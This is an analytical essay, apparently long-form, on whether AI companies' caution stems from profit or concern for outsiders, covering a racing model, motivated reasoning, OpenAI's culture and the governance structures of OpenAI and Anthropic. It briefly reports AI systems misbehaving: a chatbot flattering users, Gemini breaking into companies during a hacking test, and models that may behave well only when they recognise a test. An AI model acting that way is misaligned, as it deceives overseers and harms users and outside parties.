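Suppose that delaying a release would cost a company $300 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2%. An incident would cost the company $12 billion in lost customers and legal claims, and do $60 billion of damage to outsiders. On average, the delay would save the company 3% of $12 billion, or $360 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the company would wait even if it ignored the harm to outsiders.

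Now suppose that victims could trace only half of such incidents to the company. The expected saving falls to $180 million. With *k* again as the weight on a dollar of harm to others, and amounts in millions of dollars, the company waits when

180 + 1,800*k* > 300

which is to say when *k* is above one fifteenth. Someone who sees only that a company waited can't tell whether it cared about strangers or expected to get caught.

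Anthropic's strategy under Amodei relies partly on caution being commercially valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", and he called for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Competition for recruits could encourage this. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice.

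Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates will praise whatever Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks that if Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, getting other companies to meet them isn't worth a faster race.

All of the cautious decisions described above could have paid in some way:

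| Decision | What the company gave up | How caution could have paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws HH | A version that test users returned to more often | It ended the public ridicule |
| OpenAI pauses training | Weeks of progress | It lowered the risk of another attack on an outside company |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An upgrade to sell in October | It avoided angry customers and legal claims |
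| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps contractors' business | It appealed to staff and customers who dislike such uses |
| Anthropic delays training | At least six weeks of its lead | It helped protect the company's most valuable property from theft |

Amodei's critics suspect motives like these. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about commercial incentives but notes that he called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. By November, Amodei also wanted Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Supporting this rule isn't obviously selfish. A leading company might welcome it because it would also slow rivals, but the company with the newest model would have to wait while others caught up.

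### What would count against the profit explanation?

If any gain in reputation, however distant, counts as profit, nothing a company does could refute the profit explanation, so its supporters need to say in advance which cautious acts would be unprofitable.

The most direct evidence against the profit explanation would be a document, written before executives chose caution, showing that they expected it to lose money even in the long run. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. A short-term cost doesn't rule out a profit motive, because a company may accept one as an investment. Lawsuits exposed DuPont's internal calculations about C8, and the families suing OpenAI over deaths may eventually get similar documents from that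 company.

Caution that nobody outside the company knows about is also strong evidence, because it can't improve the company's reputation. The nearest example is Anthropic's delay of the first version of Claude. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic had held the model back for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and became the fastest-growing consumer product in history, and Claude followed in March 2023. But Anthropic couldn't have known in advance how big the market would be, and although the delay was secret at the time, Amodei now gets some credit for it by talking about it publicly.

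If companies with the same incentives behaved differently, that would suggest that the people matter. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI still had none in its launch process in April 2025. That may reflect who worked there, but the companies' incentives also differed. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which lose money when a model agrees with their mistakes, while ChatGPT depended more on ordinary people coming back every day.

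January 2027 will provide a better test. If Anthropic's security still falls short, a rival has released a clearly better model and customers are leaving, the profit explanation predicts that Anthropic will find a reason to begin training. If it keeps waiting, that would be evidence against the profit explanation. If it begins, the motive may be profit, or its leaders may sincerely think that falling behind a careless rival is more dangerous.

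So far, the companies are known to have given up an upgrade, a contract and some weeks of training, all losses they could absorb. None has publicly given up its leading product or its place in the race. We would expect this record from companies that seek only profit, but also from companies whose leaders care about strangers up to a limit. It is evidence against the claim that these leaders would make any sacrifice for safety, and against the claim that they never make one.

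### The decisions outsiders don't see

Even this pattern comes from an unrepresentative sample. Suppose AI companies make 100 close decisions, 40 of them cautious. If they announce half of the cautious ones and outsiders discover a tenth of the 60 risky ones, the public sees 20 cautious decisions and 6 risky ones. The companies then look cautious 77% of the time instead of 40%. If companies keep quiet about delays and journalists are good at uncovering scandals, the companies look less cautious than they are.

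How much the public learns about a decision also depends on how it comes to light. The public found out about HH because users could see the flattery, and OpenAI explained its testing only after withdrawing the model. Other failures stay hidden longer. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities in May 2026, and Google reported this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

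## Would AI companies take the same risks without the profit motive?

If a foundation paid every frontier AI company's bills and kept everything the companies earned, nobody at these companies could get richer by releasing a model early or go bankrupt by waiting. But their leaders might still want to be first or distrust their rivals, and their staff would at first keep the same working habits. If these motives and habits were enough to produce the same risky releases, the profit motive would matter less than its critics think.

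### A race with no prize money

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how far teams would cut their precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ* |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
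| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |
| *µ* | How much capability counts compared with cutting corners |

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and nothing if there is a disaster.

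Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 points. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it loses only when its rival is more capable by over 0.1, which happens 40.5% of the time. It wins the other 59.5%, so it expects 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54 points. It therefore cuts its safety, and its rival has the same reason to.

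The cutting stops at *s* = 0.5. At that level each team expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, and going down to 0.4 would bring only 0.4 × 0.595, or about 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. It matches the paper's general formula for teams that don't know anyone's capability,

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful. Both would prefer that, but neither can get there by itself.

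Teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have much chance of winning, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to take them to stay ahead. For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the rival's is 0.6 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The rival could then draw level only by giving up all its precautions, which would make winning worthless.

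The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These results aren't forecasts. The model has a single finish line, while real AI companies have overtaken one another many times and have stayed in business after coming second with one model. The model would fit better if an AI that can improve itself gave whoever built it first a permanent lead, as some people at these companies expect. The teams in the model also can't make agreements with each other, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust or merging teams would reduce the danger.

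### What money adds to the race

The teams in this model want to win, but the model does not include money. The point a team gets for a safe outcome could stand for fame, national security or a better world just as well as for profit, though the paper once calls such an outcome "successful and profitable".

The obvious objection is that, in real life, money is much of the reason companies want to win. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while competing fiercely with each other. A company with the best model can expect more customers and a higher share price.

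The model can be extended to include this. Suppose that half of what a team gains from success is money and the other half is the good its AI does. If a rival wins, the team loses the money but still gets some of the good. If the team thinks the rival's AI would do half as much good as its own, it values the rival's success at 0.25 points, so *e* is 0.75. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, the formula gives a safety level of two thirds and a 33% chance of disaster.

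If the foundation takes the money away, the good the AI would do is the only reward left, so it becomes worth the full point, and the rival's success is worth half a point. Enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, and both teams take every precaution. But if each team thinks the other's AI would do no good at all, *e* is 1 with or without the money, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. How much the profit motive contributes to a race therefore depends on how much the racers distrust each other for other reasons.

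The companies also have reasons other than profit. Fortune also reports that both companies want to outpace Chinese AI developers, and a government could want that without seeking a profit.

Even if an AI company's leaders cared only about being first, they would still depend on investors who care about profit. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and most of the people who fund such commitments expect a return. Without those investors, the race between AI companies would probably be much slower, unless a government paid for it, as the American government did for the Manhattan Project.

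### Believing that your own company is the safest

Musk has given a reason for racing that doesn't mention money. In June 2025, he told young founders at the startup investor Y Combinator that he had been slow to work on AI, then realised it was happening with or without him, and would rather take part than watch. He also owns a large share of xAI, so he stands to gain financially whatever his motive. He could reason this way without being any more careful than his rivals. His reasoning also assumes that one more competitor makes little difference, but in the model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's.

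Amodei and his company go further and claim that Anthropic's presence makes the race safer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 on how the model should behave, describes the company's strategy as a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. A leading company can study the most capable models and has more influence on governments and the rest of the industry. The constitution treats commercial success as a means to this influence, and says the company should be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it.

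Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is consistent with that bet. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes the essay as a proposal to slow AI development in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic took the first step alone, but the other two need the agreement of others. Amodei was asking the whole field to slow down together, which would let Anthropic keep its position. In another report, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI's development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. That condition matters because a company that thinks a slowdown is impossible can regret the race and still continue developing AI.

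The bet succeeds only if Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful than to make them hurry. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, came to doubt that it does. In a letter published in late November 2026, Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and accuses no one of greed. But if a company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes a good deed in itself, which makes it easier to justify giving up a precaution that would slow it down.

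On this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step may have looked small and well meant, but the last position is close to the opposite of the first.

Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies giving way to competition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic also decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company doesn't store a customer's data, and then reversed the decision. Keeping data makes misuse easier to spot, but many businesses don't want a supplier to keep theirs. The reversal could simply have been meant to please customers, but an employee who believed that Anthropic had to stay ahead for the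 world's sake could also have supported it.

The letter also credits Anthropic with sacrifices, including delaying its next model and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But it concludes that the company has sped up the race overall, by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. Anthropic has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on its models' answers (distillation). Zarkesh doesn't measure any of these effects, and OpenAI and Google would have had reasons to hurry even without Anthropic.

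The letter is more persuasive about distrust. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead. This gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of them, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend. In the race model, *e* could stay high even after the rivals became more careful.

Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and which companies normally keep secret. OpenAI released the figures without any assurance that its rivals would do the same, and they could help companies that want to slow down agree on a pace. But they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits it. Almost any measure would favour some company, so a company that distrusts its rivals will always have a decent argument for refusing an agreement.

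The race model supports part of this hope. With two teams and *µ* = 1, disclosing capabilities each team had kept private cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% when *e* is 0.5, but has no effect when *e* is 1. If capability counts for more (*µ* = 2) and *e* is 1, disclosure raises the chance from 33% to 42%. Disclosure could therefore backfire between companies that still see each other's success as a catastrophe.

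### How people come to believe what suits them

Zarkesh writes of recognising the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving Anthropic. In motivated reasoning, people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true, while sincerely thinking that the evidence led them there. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people need a case that would convince a neutral person before they can believe what they want to, and that they get one by being selective about which evidence they look for and how hard they check it.

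This could happen at an AI company when an employee reads ten reports about a rival, each with a 60% chance of being right. Five say the rival is careless and five say it is careful, so if she had no opinion beforehand, she should still put the chance that it is careless at 50%. She accepts the five critical reports without checking them. She checks the five favourable ones closely and discards three because she finds flaws in them. She might have found flaws in the critical reports too if she had looked. With five critical reports and two favourable ones left, she now puts the chance at 77%. She has been honest, and she has checked more reports than most people would.

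In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment that shows how little it takes to bias people in this way. They gave pairs of participants the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a settlement. Each also guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for a good guess.

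Participants who knew their role before they read the file disagreed about the award by about $18,500 on average, with the plaintiffs guessing higher. The gap was about $6,900 among those who learned their role afterwards. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Everyone had the same incentives, so the difference came from reading the evidence after being assigned a side. Most AI researchers similarly learn about rival companies while working for a competitor.

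Participants in that experiment earned more money from a better settlement, but people can also be biased by wanting to think well of themselves. Zarkesh describes how unsettling it was to consider that work that had been a source of pride might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder to dismiss as Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns about AI. This kind of bias could remain even if the foundation removed everybody's shares.

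Anthropic's staff could have a motive to think badly of OpenAI and still be right about it, and the only way to find out is to look at what OpenAI does. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the danger better, but he still wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Fortune. If he was right, understanding the risk better wasn't enough to keep Anthropic out of the AI race, though it may have affected how carefully the company developed AI.

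### What stated motives are worth

One reason to discount what people say about why they build dangerous AI is that motivated reasoning may hide their real motives from them. Another is that greedy and altruistic founders would say much the same thing. Suppose 95% of founders who mainly want to help humanity say so publicly, and 90% of those who mainly want to get rich make the same claim. If you thought the two kinds were equally common, hearing a founder make this claim should raise your estimate that the founder is altruistic from 50% to about 51%.

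Even the motives behind warnings are unclear. Fortune notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about the danger of their products to make them seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had nothing obvious to sell. But people who leave AI companies also have reputations to protect, and after years of building powerful models they may prefer to remember being overruled. Landymore points out that public resignations can be self-exonerating advertisements for the person leaving, or for a new company that promises to be safer.

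Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark makes him look worse, so it is better evidence of his views than a reassuring one would be. It suggests that some of OpenAI's conflict with its safety researchers comes from Altman's own views, which he might hold even without investors.

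### Trial and error at OpenAI

David Robinson blames OpenAI's culture, rather than greed or bad intentions, for what goes wrong there. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, helped write its rules for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices".

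Robinson worries about how OpenAI's staff approach problems. The company has thrived by trial and error, and he thinks its safety work starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the moment needs a humility "that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". People can think this way without putting money above safety, because someone who has fixed every previous problem after launch may sincerely expect to fix the next one.

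OpenAI has long defended gradual releases as a safety measure, arguing that they give society time to adapt and reveal problems that no laboratory test would find. This worked fairly well for a chatbot that flattered its users, because they noticed within days and OpenAI could restore an older version. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. Robinson also warns that models may recognise a test and behave well only during it, as in the invented case of the junior researcher. A company can't learn much from tests in which the model hides its errors.

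An AI safety employee who quit his job wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. He says in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

Culture could matter so much because it can weaken every safeguard at once. If a company has three independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten, all three fail together only once in a thousand launches. Now suppose that in 5% of launches, a deadline leads staff to rush all three, and that rushed safeguards always fail. The chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth safeguard would hardly help if the same people rushed that one too.

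The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because engineers understand how a reactor can melt down, but nobody understands as well how an AI system might escape control. AI companies therefore can't simply copy the nuclear industry's procedures. Robinson accepts part of this, since he also says that developers need new science before they build much more capable systems. Nuclear power and aviation also learned much of their caution from accidents. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An industry that has to get something right the first time can borrow the habits of these industries but can't wait to learn from accidents.

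OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These additional layers answer one of Robinson's complaints, but not his complaint about optimism, which would affect how the company reacts to the evaluators' findings.

Three other safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describe the culture differently. OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, according to Mint for breaking the company's rules on sensitive information, and they wrote an open letter to its safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that before they were fired, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which was part of what made OpenAI special. They worry that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the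 Frontier" letter, so optimism about solving problems later is far from universal there.

Robinson and these researchers can both be right, since employees may be free to object to a release at a company that launches anyway. But if "culture" covers both the confidence that leads a company to launch and the openness that lets staff complain about the launch, it can explain almost any decision after the fact. Robinson's version is useful because it predicts that OpenAI will keep finding serious problems late and fixing them afterwards, even when nobody wanted to take a risk.

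### Is the culture separate from the money?

Some of the behaviour Robinson criticises looks commercially motivated. He describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", and each launch is a product that OpenAI sells. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that products had pushed safety aside over several years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). On his account, commerce had worsened a culture that was once better.

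Staff turnover is one way that could have happened. By August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were still at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, who had left by then, said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Over the same months, OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to run strategic initiatives. Such a selection effect could change a company's habits as well as its average views.

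Other evidence suggests that culture can do harm without a profit motive. NASA has no shareholders, but its managers slowly learned to accept damaged O-rings. For-profit organizations can also be careful. Private companies run many nuclear plants and airports, including some of the careful ones that Robinson admires. Regulators can close them down, which costs their owners money. So the profit motive doesn't make a culture reckless by itself, but it does little to correct a reckless one if the company can keep selling while it fixes its mistakes.

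Success can also turn a commercial habit into a conviction. OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly and became famous for it, and the people who had pushed for quick releases could cite its success. Revenue then paid for more staff, who learned the job from them. After a few years, an engineer might defend launching early as the way to build good software, without thinking about revenue.

The foundation in the thought experiment would inherit those engineers. They would have one less reason to hurry, but they would probably work in much the same way for the first few launches. Change would take longer and depend on whom the foundation hired and promoted. If it kept rewarding the people who launched the most, the old culture could last for years even though the foundation made no profit from it.

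## Can a company's legal form hold the profit motive back?

Foundations will not fund every frontier AI company, but a company can change its own rules about who votes, what its directors owe to shareholders and how much investors may earn. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this to protect their missions from commercial pressure. Whether such changes help depends partly on how much freedom directors would have without them.

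### What directors owe to shareholders

Many people believe that American law forces companies to make as much money as possible, and they usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 Michigan supreme court case. Henry Ford's company had far more cash than it needed, but he stopped paying special dividends so he could cut prices and build a huge new factory. He said the company had made too much profit and that he wanted to share the benefits with workers and customers. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

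The court ruled that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to block the factory, because "judges are not business experts". If Ford had defended his low prices as a way to sell more cars, the company might not have had to pay the dividends either.

In 2010, a court in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, decided a similar case, *eBay v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, which let people post most advertisements for free, and eBay owned 28% of the company. Newmark and Buckmaster wanted to protect the site's public-spirited culture even after their deaths, so they adopted a plan that would have made it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. The judge struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit company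 can't openly use their powers to avoid increasing its value to shareholders. He didn't order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, though, and most of them remained free.

The business judgment rule gives directors this much freedom. Courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. To overturn a decision, a shareholder has to show something like a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. The founder in the invented case could therefore wait six weeks, lose $100 million and explain that a disaster would have bankrupted the company. A judge would not ask how much the founder had privately weighed the interests of people outside the company. Shareholders who dislike a company's caution mostly respond by voting out directors or selling their shares.

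The law is stricter when directors sell the whole company for cash, because Delaware's courts then expect them to get the best price they reasonably can. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in an Associated Press story. Elon Musk's offer in 2022 was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

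### What a public benefit corporation adds

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies register as public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares, gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who must balance these interests could reject an offer like Musk's because they distrusted the buyer.

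But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. In the invented case, it requires directors only to set *k*, the weight on a dollar of harm to outsiders, above zero. The founder with a *k* of 0.1 released the model, and could honestly claim to have balanced everyone's interests first.

The duty is also hard to enforce. Delaware law protects a director who was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they may lose money if they win. In a listed company, they also need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first share price of $83, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares. Someone harmed by a model might be able to sue for damages, but not for a failure to balance.

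A stated duty could still matter without lawsuits. In Armstrong's boardroom exercise about a deadly drug, it mattered only when the groups also saw what customers would lose. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its purpose every two years, but only to shareholders and by standards its own board chooses.

There are few precedents for how a public benefit corporation behaves under pressure. The Associated Press names publicly traded examples such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, but both are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither sells anything that could cause a catastrophe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the agency that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

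### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2017, its founders expected to need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than donors were likely to give, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk, one of the founders, took part in these talks but left the board in 2018 after a disagreement over who would control the company.

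In 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a for-profit company under its control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

A cap like this can weaken the profit motive when the stakes are very high. Suppose investors have put in $1 billion, so they can receive at most $100 billion. Delaying a model would certainly bring them $90 billion, while releasing it now has a 60% chance of bringing $300 billion and a 40% chance of ruining the company. Without the cap, releasing is worth $180 billion to them on average, so they want to release. With the cap, it is worth 60% of $100 billion, or $60 billion, so they would rather wait. But if the possible returns on the same investment were only a tenth as large, the cap would make no difference, because even the best outcome,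 $30 billion, would be below it.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to increase profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. That gave them little protection from staff and investors, whose pressure led them to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023, five days after dismissing him.

The profit cap lasted two more years. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but reserved the right to cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities.

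OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general obtained this condition, which goes beyond what Delaware law requires.

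This rule could be powerful, but much depends on what counts as a safety question. OpenAI's staff treated the flattery of HH, the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, largely as a matter of tone, and directors might have done the same. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The agreement may not be permanent. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

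Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had taken about $38 million in donations from him on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity, and had then enriched themselves. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose, but it showed how hard it is for even a very rich donor to enforce such a purpose years later.

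### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

After the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation from early on, so its directors had to consider shareholders' interests as well as its mission.

Its prospectus of October 2026 divides power between five kinds of shares:

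| Class | Who holds it | What they can vote on | Share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
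| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, so any four of the seven can outvote every other shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The seven own about 10% of Anthropic in nearly equal stakes, so four people who own less than 6% of the company can decide most questions that go to its shareholders.

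The trust is supposed to keep the founders and everyone else to the company's purpose. Its five trustees have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and they don't gain financially if Anthropic does well. The trust formally elects most of the board, but it freely chooses only three of the seven directors. The other shareholders, in effect the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that person, and the Associated Press expects the founders to control that committee.

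Suppose the board votes on whether to stop a dangerous release. The trust's three directors want to stop it, the founders' three don't, and the seventh director sides with the founders. The release goes ahead, and the trust can't replace the director who cast the deciding vote. Gadinis similarly said that trustees who disagree with the company would have to make the effort to remove directors and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees also can't intervene in everyday decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they have no direct power to dismiss Amodei.

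Other people can also overrule the trust. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule it if they act together. That is probably better protection against outside investors. But most employees also own shares, and at OpenAI a staff revolt in 2023 defeated the board that was meant to be independent of financial interests. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

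Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial interests conflict with Anthropic's mission. Usually it would be the founders. Anthropic's trust can make it harder for them to avoid saying no by choosing directors who will ask awkward questions, but it probably can't force a refusal that most of the founders oppose.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The reference to long-term interests is unusual, because a company that promised to be careful only because care is eventually profitable wouldn't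 need to include it.

Still, the warning only permits Anthropic to give up money for its purpose and doesn't oblige it to. It also helps to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic also said it couldn't assure investors that it would achieve its purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

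Investors weren't put off. Anthropic had hoped to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, and got $83. On 19 November 2026, their first day of trading on the Nasdaq, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering and a private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion.

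The buyers may have accepted the founders' right to put humanity first because they doubted it would ever cost them much. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before the sale, from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. The cuts followed a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. The article doesn't mention anyone lowering an estimate because of the trust.

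Kreps worries that the people in charge may not recognise the public benefit. She described Silicon Valley as a bubble where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and so might not ask the right questions about how to measure that good. She also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would relax their models' restrictions if Chinese competitors' models answered anything. A duty to balance interests wouldn't prevent this, since directors could sincerely decide that humanity was better off with their model in the lead.

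Gadinis was more hopeful about publicity. A listed company has to answer questions from regulators and investors, and he thinks this could matter as much as the formal structure. The prospectus has already helped a little by giving outsiders some evidence that Anthropic's training delay was real. But investors mainly ask about risks to the share price, which leaves out most of the harm to strangers.

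### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics of AI companies think none of these arrangements matters much. They argue that only profit-seeking investors and large technology companies can fund the training of the best models. Those backers won't pay for models that a company might refuse to sell, so they will take their money and computers to a less scrupulous competitor. A careful company must then either behave as if it cared only about profit or fall behind. On this view, every company that stays at the frontier ends up maximising profit, whatever its founders want or its charter requires.

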